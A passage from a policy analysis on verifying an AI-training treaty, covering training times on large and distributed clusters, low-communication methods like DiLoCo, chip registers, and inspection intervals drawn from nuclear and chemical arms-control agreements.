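A simple formula describes CoreWeave's June results well:

time in minutes = 9,600 ÷ chips + 0.85

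Only the first part shrinks as the number of chips grows. These two constants fit the times for 2,048 and 8,192 chips exactly, and they predict 3.2 minutes for 4,096 chips, where CoreWeave measured 3.09. On 100,000 chips, twelve times as many as in CoreWeave's largest cluster, the formula gives 0.95 minutes, which is only about twice as fast.

The fixed part can shrink. By November, 8,192 GB300s needed 1.53 minutes for the same test, a quarter less than in June. A larger model also gives each chip more to compute between exchanges, so a run of 10^26 FLOP should scale to more chips than this test did. OpenAI's use of more than 100,000 chips for GPT-6 Astra suggests that it does, although OpenAI has not published that run's efficiency.

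Reinforcement learning seems to scale less well at a single site. The November round included a new test of it, and Hardwareluxx found that both Rubin and GB300 gained much less from extra chips on that test than on DeepSeek-V3. If a violator cuts pretraining to a few days, post-training may therefore take longer than pretraining.

#### Hardware failures

A bigger cluster breaks down more often. Unplanned interruptions stopped Llama's training run on 16,384 chips about every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop about every 30 minutes, and the 550,000 chips at Colossus 2 would stop every five or six minutes.

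A run of fixed size has about the same number of failures on a larger cluster, because ten times as many chips work for a tenth of the time. But each failure can idle the whole cluster. If a restart takes five minutes, Llama's cluster would lose about 3% of its time and a cluster of 100,000 chips about 17%. A cluster as large as Colossus 2 would make almost no progress. Developers who train at that scale need more reliable hardware than Meta had in 2024 and ways to replace a broken machine while the others keep working.

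### Better algorithms and a fixed threshold

Larger clusters shorten a run of a given size. A violator aiming for a certain level of capability can also use better algorithms to reduce the size of the run. Improved model designs, training methods and data let developers reach the same performance with fewer FLOP each year, about a third as many as the year before by Epoch AI's estimate.

DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and generally performs better, but its training took 3.3×10^24 FLOP, compared with an estimated 2.1×10^25 for GPT-4. That is a 6.4-fold reduction, or about 2.9-fold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate. However, this is only one pair of models, and the figure for GPT-4 is uncertain.

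A threshold in FLOP does not move with this progress. If the required FLOP fall by a factor of r each year, a capability drops below the threshold after t years:

t = ln(FLOP needed today ÷ threshold) ÷ ln r

If a model needs 10^26 FLOP to train today and that requirement falls threefold each year, developers could train an equally capable model below the MIRI draft's 10^24 FLOP ban after 4.2 years. At twofold and sixfold, the ends of Epoch AI's range, the wait would be 6.6 and 2.6 years. After that, a state could get the capability without a forbidden run, and inspectors looking for large runs would have nothing to find. A treaty that slowed research would lengthen the wait, to about 11 years at the 50% yearly gain that Rahman assumes for a world with a treaty.

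The treaty body could lower the threshold to keep up, but cutting it to a third would reduce the shortest forbidden run at the reference site from 5.6 hours to less than two.

If capacity at the largest site doubles every seven months, it grows about 3.3-fold a year. Better algorithms also cut the compute needed to reach a fixed capability threefold a year. Together, these trends cut the training time for that capability by a factor of about ten each year. A capability that takes 23 days to reach at the largest site this year would take a little over two days at the largest site next year, if both trends continued and the extra chips worked at full efficiency.

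### Long runs at the frontier, short runs at the threshold

Frontier runs have stayed long because developers use new chips to train bigger models. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), larger clusters have probably been the biggest driver of growth in frontier training compute since 2018, though longer runs and faster chips have also been important. If developers keep using new chips this way, frontier runs will still take several months however large clusters become. A 90-day run at Colossus 2's assumed speed would use about 5×10^27 FLOP, 15 times as much as Grok 3's and more than 5,000 times the MIRI threshold.

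Runs of a fixed size have become much shorter over the same period. GPT-4's training lasted 90 to 100 days. The same number of FLOP would take about five days at the reference site and 19 hours at Fairwater Atlanta. Grok 3's run, which took about 90 days, would take 13 or 14 days at Fairwater. With a realistic minimum time per update, some of these times would rise to several days, but all would remain far shorter than the original runs.

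Both trends matter for a treaty because violators could have different goals. A state that wanted to match the most advanced models that would exist without a treaty would need months even at the largest sites, so inspectors would have a fair chance of arriving during the run. But a working treaty would keep legal models near its threshold, so a state could gain an advantage with a smaller run. A run of 10^26 FLOP, 100 times the MIRI limit, would take one to four weeks at a large site. A run just above the limit could finish in about a day.

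Stopping the construction of new data centers would not lengthen these runs, because sites that can finish them quickly already exist. At 50% utilization, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 90 days on about 26,000 H100-equivalents and less on a larger cluster. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 90 days on about 260, which would fit in a few racks.

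## How training spread over many sites changes the timing

The runs compared so far each took place at one site. Decentralized training spreads a run over several sites, so no single site has to be large. A company may link a few of its own big data centers, or many small sites may take part over the internet. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, use "distributed" for a run that one developer coordinates across distant data centers and "decentralised" for a run by many contributors who pool their chips without a central coordinator. Other writers use the two words interchangeably. A state that broke a treaty might fit neither definition, since it could centrally coordinate a run across many small sites.

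### Large sites linked by fiber

Frontier developers already train across several data centers. According to Kryś and colleagues, OpenAI did so for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5, though neither company has published the distances between the sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* adds that Google trained Gemini 2.5 across neighboring data center buildings, and that NVIDIA tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

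In the usual method, every site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch. The sites then exchange their corrections to the model and all make the same update before starting the next batch. Because they do this for every batch, the developer needs very fast cables between them.

To see how far this method could go, Epoch AI planned a 100-day run of 5×10^28 FLOP. It would use 10 gigawatts of power across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of fiber. Each update would take about 4.8 seconds of computing, and communication would add up to a quarter of a second, or at most five days over the whole run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

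Sites like these would be easy to find, since each would have about 400,000 H100-equivalents on average, four times as many as the reference site. A smaller run of 10^26 FLOP would still take at least roughly nine days, however many chips were linked.

### How low-communication training works

Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for this method. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, exchanging the corrections for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days per update. Epoch AI calculated that the whole run would take 5,000 years.

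Low-communication training avoids most of that traffic by letting the sites work alone for long stretches. The best-known version is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind's researchers introduced in 2023. It repeats four steps:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own part of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of updates, often 100 to 500.
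3. Each site works out how much its parameters have changed since the start of the round.
4. The sites send one another these changes, average them, and apply the average to the shared model, which becomes the starting point for the next round.

The last step can be written as:

new parameters = old parameters − α × average of (old parameters − site's parameters)

The number α controls how far the shared model moves. If α is 1, the new model is the average of the sites' models. DiLoCo also carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, which produces a much better model than plain averaging.

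Merging every 500 updates cuts the traffic 500-fold. Developers can reduce it further by sending each number with fewer digits, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for a later round.

The price is that some of the computing goes to waste. In ordinary training, all chips calculate their corrections for the same model. In DiLoCo, the copies drift apart between merges, and a correction that improves one copy may not suit another. The average then keeps only part of what each site learned. The waste grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI reads the published experiments as showing that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, the extra FLOP needed for N sites is:

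FLOP multiplier = 1.5^(log₈ N)

With 10,000 sites, a run would need an estimated six times as many FLOP to produce an equally good model. This estimate is a long extrapolation from experiments with few sites, and it leaves out the time that chips spend waiting for a merge.

### The record so far

Two training runs done over the internet are documented in enough detail to compare them with training at a single site. The last column of the table shows how long the reference site would need for each one if all its chips could work on such a small run at once.

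| Run | Parameters | FLOP | Participants | Duration | Time at the reference site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6×10^22 | 30 contributors, up to 14 machines at a time | 42 days | 20 minutes |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8×10^23 | at least 70, up to 20 at a time | about 80 days (estimate) | 2.6 hours |

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes INTELLECT-1, organized by the American startup Prime Intellect, as the first training run of its size to span three continents. Each machine had eight H100s and trained alone for about 38 minutes between merges with the others. A merge typically took less than two minutes when all the machines were in the United States and nearly eight when they were spread around the world, so the chips spent 96% of their time computing in the first case and 83% in the second. Machines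 could join or leave one by one without much trouble, but when four of twelve dropped out at once, the engineers chose to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used eight times as many FLOP and let anyone with suitable hardware take part. A blockchain-based system scored the contributions and chose which ones to merge. Participants needed at least eight B200s, a newer Nvidia chip, and trained for 20 minutes between merges that took about 70 seconds. The report gives no total duration, but its other figures imply roughly 80 days. An average of 16.9 participants together processed about 200 million tokens per round, so 1.1 trillion tokens took about 5,500 rounds of 21 minutes.

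Covenant-72B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster in 2023 on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on a widely used test of general knowledge, and Llama 2 70B scored 65.6%. Lidin and colleagues note that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models differ in data and training recipe. Even so, the result is evidence that training over the internet can produce a competent model, though one about three years behind the frontier.

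Google's work is closer to what a large company or a state might do. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reported that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Existing connections between data centers can be that fast, so the method doesn't need new cables. Training finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional merging, but Google has not published the duration or the number of chips.

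In Decoupled DiLoCo, unlike the original, no group of chips has to wait for the others. A central program merges whatever changes have arrived, gives more weight to groups that have processed more data, and lets a group that has broken down catch up later. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports similar quality to conventional training at every model size tested, up to 9 billion parameters. In simulations of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, a system split into eight groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a conventional cluster. The team simulated these failures because it had only thousands of real chips.

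These results matter even for a run at a single site, because the largest sites could come closer to their theoretical speed if a breakdown stopped only one group instead of the whole cluster. The method can also add spare chips in other places during a run. In one experiment with a 2-billion-parameter model, quadrupling the number of groups for part of the run cut training time to 62% of the original, compared with a best possible result of 50%.

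### How large internet runs could become

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest frontier models. The computation used in these internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, four times as fast as in frontier training. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubted that their developers could gather enough chips this decade.

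The published runs suggest slower growth. Covenant-72B was eight times the size of INTELLECT-1 and came out about 16 months later. That is growth of a little under fivefold a year, no faster than the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but Epoch AI probably also overestimated the speed of the network that trained Covenant-72B. It estimated 9×10^17 FLOP/s of useful work, while the timings that Lidin and colleagues published imply about 7×10^16.

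To estimate how much computing volunteers might contribute, Epoch AI looked at Folding@home, a project in which people lend their computers to simulate how proteins move. At its peak it reached 2.43×10^18 FLOP/s, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. A training network that fast would take five days for a run of 10^24 FLOP, 100 days for about 2×10^25 FLOP (roughly the size of GPT-4's run), and about 16 months for 10^26 FLOP. If the sixfold waste for 10,000 sites applies, matching a 10^26 FLOP run at one site would take almost eight years, far beyond Rahman's limit of 740 days under a treaty.

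Kryś and colleagues warn that protein simulation is very different work from training a model, so Folding@home's speed is only a rough guide. The Bitcoin network gives a much higher figure. Epoch AI values the network's equipment at about $30 billion, enough money to build a one-gigawatt AI data center that could train a model with 3×10^27 FLOP. But Bitcoin pays the people who run its machines, and no AI project has attracted money on that scale.

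These estimates cover volunteers and small companies. A state that already had the chips would not need to recruit anyone, so the size of today's volunteer networks is weak evidence of what a state could do in secret.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pretraining, because machines can generate its attempts separately, even with a copy of the model that is a few updates out of date. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines to generate attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model, according to Epoch AI. Generating attempts used four times as much computing as updating the model. Inspectors could therefore miss this later stage of training even if pretraining stayed in large data centers.

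### From how often to where

When a run is spread over declared sites, inspectors see less of it on each visit. Suppose ten sites share a run of 10^26 FLOP equally. An inspector who sees only one site's records could mistake its 10^25 FLOP share for a complete run. Even that share would be illegal under the MIRI draft, but under a treaty with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would miss the violation unless they added up the records of all ten sites.

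More sites also mean more visits. If inspectors visit each of ten sites every 90 days and space the visits evenly, they reach a site every nine days, so a 24-day run would overlap with two or three visits. If they instead visit all ten in the same week, the run can still fit into the gap that follows. Spreading a run over more sites can therefore make it easier to detect, provided the treaty body staggers its visits and its inspectors can recognize a tenth of a run.

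Inspectors do not visit sites they don't know about, so a training run spread over undeclared sites would not have to finish before an inspection. It could take 80 days, like Covenant-72B, or two years, and escape inspection either way. Inspecting declared sites twice as often would not change this.

A long run leaves more time for someone other than an inspector, such as a whistleblower or an intelligence agency, to discover it. Spreading the run over many sites also means that more people may know about it and more equipment needs power. But the published runs cannot show how likely discovery is, because none of them was secret. Prime Intellect, for example, put INTELLECT-1's progress on a public dashboard.

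Finding one site may not end the run. Training with Decoupled DiLoCo continued after researchers removed whole groups of chips, and the Covenant-72B run replaced participants who left. If inspectors closed one of twenty equal sites, the run would lose about 5% of its speed. Kryś and colleagues worry about networks with no central point that anyone could shut down, though they note that no training project had become fully decentralized by 2025.

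For these sites, then, the question becomes where to inspect rather than how often. Rahman concluded that undeclared clusters, each too small to need monitoring, could together exceed every existing or proposed threshold, though at a higher cost than training in one place. He cautions that this extrapolates far beyond the scale anyone has tested. The largest run in the table above used less than half of 10^24 FLOP, so no run there would have broken even the MIRI draft's ban.

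### How many chips could go missing

In the Transformer article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that fears about decentralized training are overstated. They say only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train frontier models, even by combining several sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips ended up, and cloud companies already know which customers rent large amounts of computing. Anyone else would have to spend millions or billions of dollars on scarce chips and suitable sites, and connect the sites with large amounts of fiber, which would be hard to do unnoticed.

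The argument is strongest for frontier runs and weakens as the threshold falls. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 90 days on about 260 H100-equivalents, and far more than a dozen companies own that many. Google's 12-billion-parameter run has also weakened the point about fiber, at least for small models. Heim and Pilz described how governments could watch companies, but under a treaty the violator may be a government, which could keep its own purchases out of the records it shares.

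Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from MIRI, also notes that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centers and that a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. But he points out that even a small untracked share can be a large number of chips. Smuggled chips may not appear in any formal record, and states may refuse to let rivals check military sites for chips.

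To keep a violator from finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP within 740 days, a register of chips would have to be nearly complete. By Epoch AI's count, the world had AI chips equal to about 15.7 million H100s in late 2025. About 3,100 H100s could finish the run in that time at 50% utilization, so the register could miss no more than roughly one chip in 5,000 if a single violator held all the missing chips. If spreading the run over many sites increased the FLOP needed sixfold, the register could miss about one in 840. Both shares would shrink if the threshold were lower or the world had more chips.

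A treaty could require monitoring of smaller clusters, but inspectors would then have many more places to check. Barnett also suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters. In the DiLoCo method, each site has to hold a full copy of the model, so a memory limit would restrict the size of the models that small sites could train together. But developers can also split a model among sites so that none holds all of it. Pluralis Research, a startup, has trained an 8-billion-parameter model that way, which suggests that a memory limit would hinder distributed training without ruling it out.

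Rahman would combine limits on memory and computing power with a chip register, whistleblower protection, checks of financial records, and challenge inspections, in which inspectors ask to visit a site because they suspect a violation. He expects these measures together to make secret runs detectable again. But Barnett considers it much easier to track new chips as they leave the factory than to find chips that companies have already sold, so the number of missing chips would depend partly on how early governments started the register.

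## How often inspectors have come under existing treaties

Chip registers, whistleblowers and intelligence work mainly help to find undeclared sites. For declared sites, a treaty has to set how often inspectors come and how much notice they give. No AI agreement has put either into practice, but arms control treaties have since the 1960s, and their negotiators also had to ask how quickly a state could cheat.

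### Intervals based on the time to make a bomb

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Its inspectors count and measure uranium and plutonium to check that none has gone missing. How often they need to do this depends on how much material a bomb takes and how quickly a state could turn it into bomb parts.

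The agency calls the amount a significant quantity, which is roughly what a state would need for one nuclear explosive, including the material lost in manufacturing. The conversion time is the time needed to turn that material into the metal parts of a weapon. The agency estimates it pessimistically, assuming the state already has hidden workshops, has practiced on substitute metals, and has built and tested every other part of the bomb.

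The agency derived a timeliness goal from the conversion time. This goal is the longest time that should pass between the removal of material and the discovery that it is missing, and it determines how often inspections take place. If inspectors should notice missing plutonium within a month, they have to check it about once a month.

The quantities and conversion times in the table come from IAEA (2022), the latest edition of the agency's *Safeguards Glossary*. The goals come from the 2001 edition, as quoted in Cochran (2005), *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Highly enriched uranium is at least 20% uranium-235, the isotope that fuels a bomb.

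| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused compounds, such as oxides | same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

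The agency can lengthen these goals for a country where it has found no sign of hidden nuclear work, and it now writes a separate inspection plan for each country. The standard safeguards agreement also limits routine inspections to one a year at facilities with very little nuclear material, and elsewhere to the minimum the agency needs to do its job. The agency must give at least 24 hours' notice at facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and at least a week's notice at others, though it may make some routine inspections unannounced.

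Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the agency's detection goals allow too much time for the most dangerous materials. The agency estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into weapon parts in seven to ten days, but its goal is to detect the loss within a month. A state that took the metal right after an inspection could finish the parts about three weeks before the next one. Cochran checked the estimate against history and found that Los Alamos must have made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in 1945.

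Cochran also argued that a month is too short for a response. IAEA staff would first have to write a report for the agency's board, and the board would have to take the matter to the UN Security Council before diplomatic pressure could begin. He added that actual inspections were less frequent than the goals required, because the agency lacked resources and member states resisted. He was a critic writing for a conference in 2005, and practice has changed since, but the gap between ten days and a month appears in the agency's own figures.

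A late inspection does less harm at a plutonium store than at a data center, because stolen plutonium is still missing after it has been made into bomb parts, so inspectors can still raise the alarm. The IAEA can therefore tolerate an interval between inspections longer than the time needed to make those parts, though its warning would come late. A treaty body that relied only on visits to detect AI training runs would not have this margin, because every chip is still in place after a run finishes.

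### Surprise visits to enrichment plants

Uranium enrichment plants are the nuclear facilities most like data centers, because the same machines can make a legal product or a forbidden one, and the owners have trade secrets to protect.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235. Most power reactors need up to 5%, and weapons about 90%. In a centrifuge plant, fast-spinning cylinders, connected by pipes in groups called cascades, each raise the concentration slightly. An operator could make weapons-grade uranium by sending the product of one cascade through another, and repeating this until the concentration was high enough. Cochran quotes the physicist Marvin Miller, who estimated that a centrifuge plant reaches steady output within hours of such a change. In older plants, which used a different process, this took months.

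Enriching uranium to 5% for reactor fuel also takes nearly four-fifths of the work needed to reach 90% for a bomb, according to Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2010) in *Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards*.

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), and Miller estimated that producing 25 kg of 90% uranium takes about 5,000 SWU. The smallest plant that Boyer and colleagues modeled produces 500,000 SWU a year, so in theory it could do this in less than four days from natural uranium, or in about one day from 5% uranium. Georges Besse II in France, planned for 8.2 million SWU a year, would need about five hours from natural uranium. A real attempt would take longer, because these estimates assume that the whole plant works on the task at full efficiency and exclude the time needed to reconnect the pipes. Still, larger plants shorten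 the task, just as larger clusters shorten a training run. In guidance for plant designers, the IAEA acknowledges that producing a significant quantity could take less time than it previously thought.

The inspection method for gas centrifuge enrichment plants dates from the early 1980s. In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology (Australia, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States) began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with inspectors from the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear agency. Operators did not want foreigners studying their centrifuges, but inspectors who never saw the cascade halls could not rule out a change in the piping. According to Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, the project settled after two and a half years on limited-frequency unannounced access, which lets inspectors enter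 the halls without warning, but only a limited number of times.

For plants of up to a million SWU a year, the project recommended four to twelve unannounced visits a year, depending on the plant's size. The operator has to let inspectors into the hall within two hours of their request. These visits are in addition to announced ones, which Miller described as monthly and several days long.

Two hours' notice gives an operator enough time to cover sensitive equipment but not to undo an illegal change to the plant. To make highly enriched uranium, an operator may have to reroute pipes, add valves or install new points for drawing off the gas. Inspectors look for these changes, measure radiation and collect samples. To catch a violation, the notice must be shorter than the time needed to clean up, as it must for a paused training run.

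According to Durst, McGinnis and colleagues (2009), in *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*, the goal is to detect within a month the production of 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Twelve unannounced visits a year match that goal on average, while four leave an average gap of three months. Neither is frequent enough to catch a plant during production if it needs only days. However, the operator cannot plan around a visit without knowing its date. Since 1996 inspectors have also taken samples from surfaces in the halls, because tiny particles of uranium escape from the equipment and show how highly it was enriched. Miller considered this a significant deterrent. A visit can therefore expose a violation that ended earlier, which makes infrequent visits much less risky than they look.

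Boyer and colleagues point out that the original method also did not address undeclared feed, where an operator secretly runs extra uranium through the plant but enriches it only to the usual level. The pipes and samples look normal because the process is legal and only the total is too high. A treaty that allowed small training runs and banned large ones would face the same difficulty.

Annual bookkeeping cannot reliably close this gap, especially at large plants. A measurement error of only 0.2% would leave the yearly accounts of a plant producing 9 million SWU uncertain by about 220 kg of uranium-235, nearly three significant quantities.

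The IAEA responded by having operators regularly submit declarations of their plant's activity to an electronic "mailbox" before they know when inspectors will come. Inspectors then arrive at random, on short notice, and compare the declarations with the uranium cylinders on site. Engineers tested this system at a plant in Gronau, Germany, and at an older one in Portsmouth, Ohio. According to the agency's design guidance, such inspections can meet the same requirements with fewer inspection days.

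### Other treaties

Other agreements gave inspectors very different amounts of access. Each notice time in the table is either the maximum or the minimum warning that the agreement sets, as the wording shows.

| Agreement | Frequency | Notice or delay | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA visits to centrifuge halls | 4–12 unannounced visits a year | access within 2 hours | in force |
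| New START | up to 18 a year by each side | at least 32 hours before arrival in the country | expired in February 2026 |
| INF Treaty, Votkinsk factory | continuous, 1988–2001 | none | treaty ended in 2019 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, routine visits | at most 2 a year at an ordinary chemical plant | at least 48 or 120 hours, depending on the chemicals | in force |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspections | at a member's request | at least 12 hours before arrival in the country, then up to 108 hours | in force |
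| 2015 Iran deal, Natanz enrichment site | daily if the IAEA asked | minimal | no longer applied |
| 2015 Iran deal, disputed sites | when the IAEA had concerns | up to 24 days | no longer applied |

New START limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. Each country could make ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. Inspectors gave 32 hours' notice of their arrival but named the site only after they landed. The host then had to stop moving weapons there within an hour. Russia had declared about 35 sites, so inspectors could visit each one every two years on average. Such infrequent visits were acceptable because an extra missile would still exist at the next visit, and satellites could watch for new silos in the meantime.

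New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) cites the failed renewal as a sign that nobody can expect such agreements, or the politics behind them, to last.

The United States chose to keep inspectors permanently at Votkinsk, a Soviet missile factory, under the INF Treaty of 1987. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, including the Soviet SS-20, but Votkinsk still made a legal missile, the SS-25, whose first stage closely resembled the SS-20's. A visit every few months could not have shown what left the factory in between. Thirty American inspectors therefore lived beside it for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari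 (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

The arrangement suited a factory with a few guarded gates and a product too large to hide. Inspectors at the gate of a data center would see chips arriving and leaving, but the trained model could leave over an ordinary network cable.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed rules for surprise visits to suspect sites, which it calls challenge inspections. Any member state can request one in another member state. The inspectors may land 12 hours after the host is notified, and the host can then delay their entry to the site for up to 108 hours, for a total of up to five days. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival, the host must start recording all vehicles leaving the site, to keep evidence from disappearing. This would not help much at a data center, where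 operators can delete logs and checkpoints without moving anything.

No state requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that one government accuse another, which governments avoid doing when the suspect has a powerful ally. For an AI treaty, they suggest that unusual computing activity trigger the inspection automatically.

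The 2015 nuclear deal gave the IAEA daily access on request to Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, but access to suspicious sites elsewhere could take much longer. Iran and the agency had 14 days to settle a dispute, a commission of the deal's members then had seven days to decide, and Iran had three more to comply. Critics feared that 24 days would let Iran remove evidence, as it had done before. Supporters answered that uranium particles are very hard to clean up. The reference site's 23-day run of 10^26 FLOP could start and finish during a 24-day delay.

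### The people behind the numbers

Andersson Sundén and colleagues count about 3,000 IAEA verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or about 2.3 per facility. These activities can include checks of a plant's design as well as inspections, so the average number of inspections is probably lower. The frequency also varies widely. Inspectors went to Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025, while a laboratory with a few grams of uranium may be inspected once a year or less.

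The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the chemical weapons treaty, has about 100 inspectors. Stationing 30 people at every site, as at Votkinsk, would take about 3,000 inspectors for the 99 large data centers that Epoch AI tracks, 30 times as many.

Recruiting inspectors might be even harder. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine learning engineers at frontier companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Not every inspector would need machine learning skills, since matching chips against a list is simpler than telling one training run from another.

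International bodies have used equipment to make up for small staffs. In a database of 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that international inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors that states sent to each other's sites. The IAEA, for example, leaves cameras and seals in place between visits. For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues likewise recommend relying first on continuous monitoring and using inspections mainly to investigate anomalies.

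### When the visits stop

The IAEA uses cameras, seals and repeated visits to maintain what it calls continuity of knowledge. Once inspectors have measured a stock of uranium, they do not need to measure it all again as long as the seals and camera records stay intact. The agency lost this continuity in Iran after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day and the inspection did not take place. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency said in a confidential report of 13 November 2026 that it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

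Inspectors can no longer confirm the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium that they had already measured, or of about 8,600 kg at lower enrichment, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Much of the highly enriched uranium was at 60% before the attacks, and 440.9 kg at that level would contain about ten significant quantities. The timeliness goal for such material is one month, and 17 months have passed. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, wrote that it could not rule out that material had been diverted. In the last three months Iran has let inspectors visit only its nuclear power plant at Bushehr, which they have visited twice.

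The IAEA says the checks are overdue. It called resuming them "critical" and wanted it done "without further delay", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In October, Grossi told the UN Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). He has also suggested that Iran could let inspectors return in small steps. At a meeting of the agency's board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

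Iran replies that it does not have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as a pretext for their strikes. Military action has followed IAEA findings twice in the last 18 months, so other governments will probably take the complaint seriously. A state that gave inspectors the location and layout of its largest data centers might also fear that inspections would lead to an attack.

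A break of this kind would do more damage to a treaty on AI training than to a nuclear one. If inspectors returned to Iran after 17 months, they could still look for the missing uranium and measure whatever they found. In the same 17 months, the reference site could complete 22 consecutive runs of 10^26 FLOP, and inspectors who counted the chips afterwards would detect none of them.

### Numbers that governments bargain over

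Technical estimates only partly explain how often inspectors come. Wan and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification, including how much inspectors could see and whether visits had to be requested. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, with large exceptions. New START scored 57, while the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, scored 19. Wan and colleagues attribute such outliers to the politics of the negotiations. The United States and the Soviet Union could demand strict checks because each had similar weapons to inspect and similar reasons to distrust the other. The scores depend on weights that Wan and colleagues chose and do not measure how many inspections took place.

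In the talks on a nuclear test ban, the number of inspections came to depend more on bargaining than on technical need. Seismic instruments in the early 1960s could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send teams to examine suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union. It asked for 20 inspections a year in 1960, then eight to ten, and by early 1963 seven. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. He believed that American officials had hinted they would accept about that many, and he suspected that inspectors would spy.

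The difference between three and seven visits a year was small in technical terms. If there had been 100 suspicious tremors a year and the Americans had picked among them at random, seven visits would have given them a 7% chance of checking any particular tremor, and three visits a 3% chance. Better seismic instruments would have improved those odds more than four extra visits, by reducing the number of unexplained tremors. But each government had publicly committed to a number, and Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty.

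Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union gave way, and the treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could detect the other's explosions from a distance. It left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspections, and both countries continued them for more than 25 years.

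## How long it takes to remove the traces

An inspection can expose a violation only if evidence remains. Nuclear inspectors have often found evidence at suspect sites even when they arrived months or years late and the owners had altered the sites. These cases are the best available guide to how long evidence survives a deliberate cleanup.

### What cleanup time measures

Cleanup time runs from the end of a training run's last update until an inspector with full access to the site could no longer tell that the run took place. It depends on the inspector's tools as well as the operator's speed. For example, a workshop can pass a walk-through long before it would pass a laboratory test of the dust on its floor.

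Operators can work on several traces at once, so the slowest one sets the total:

cleanup time = time needed to remove the slowest on-site trace

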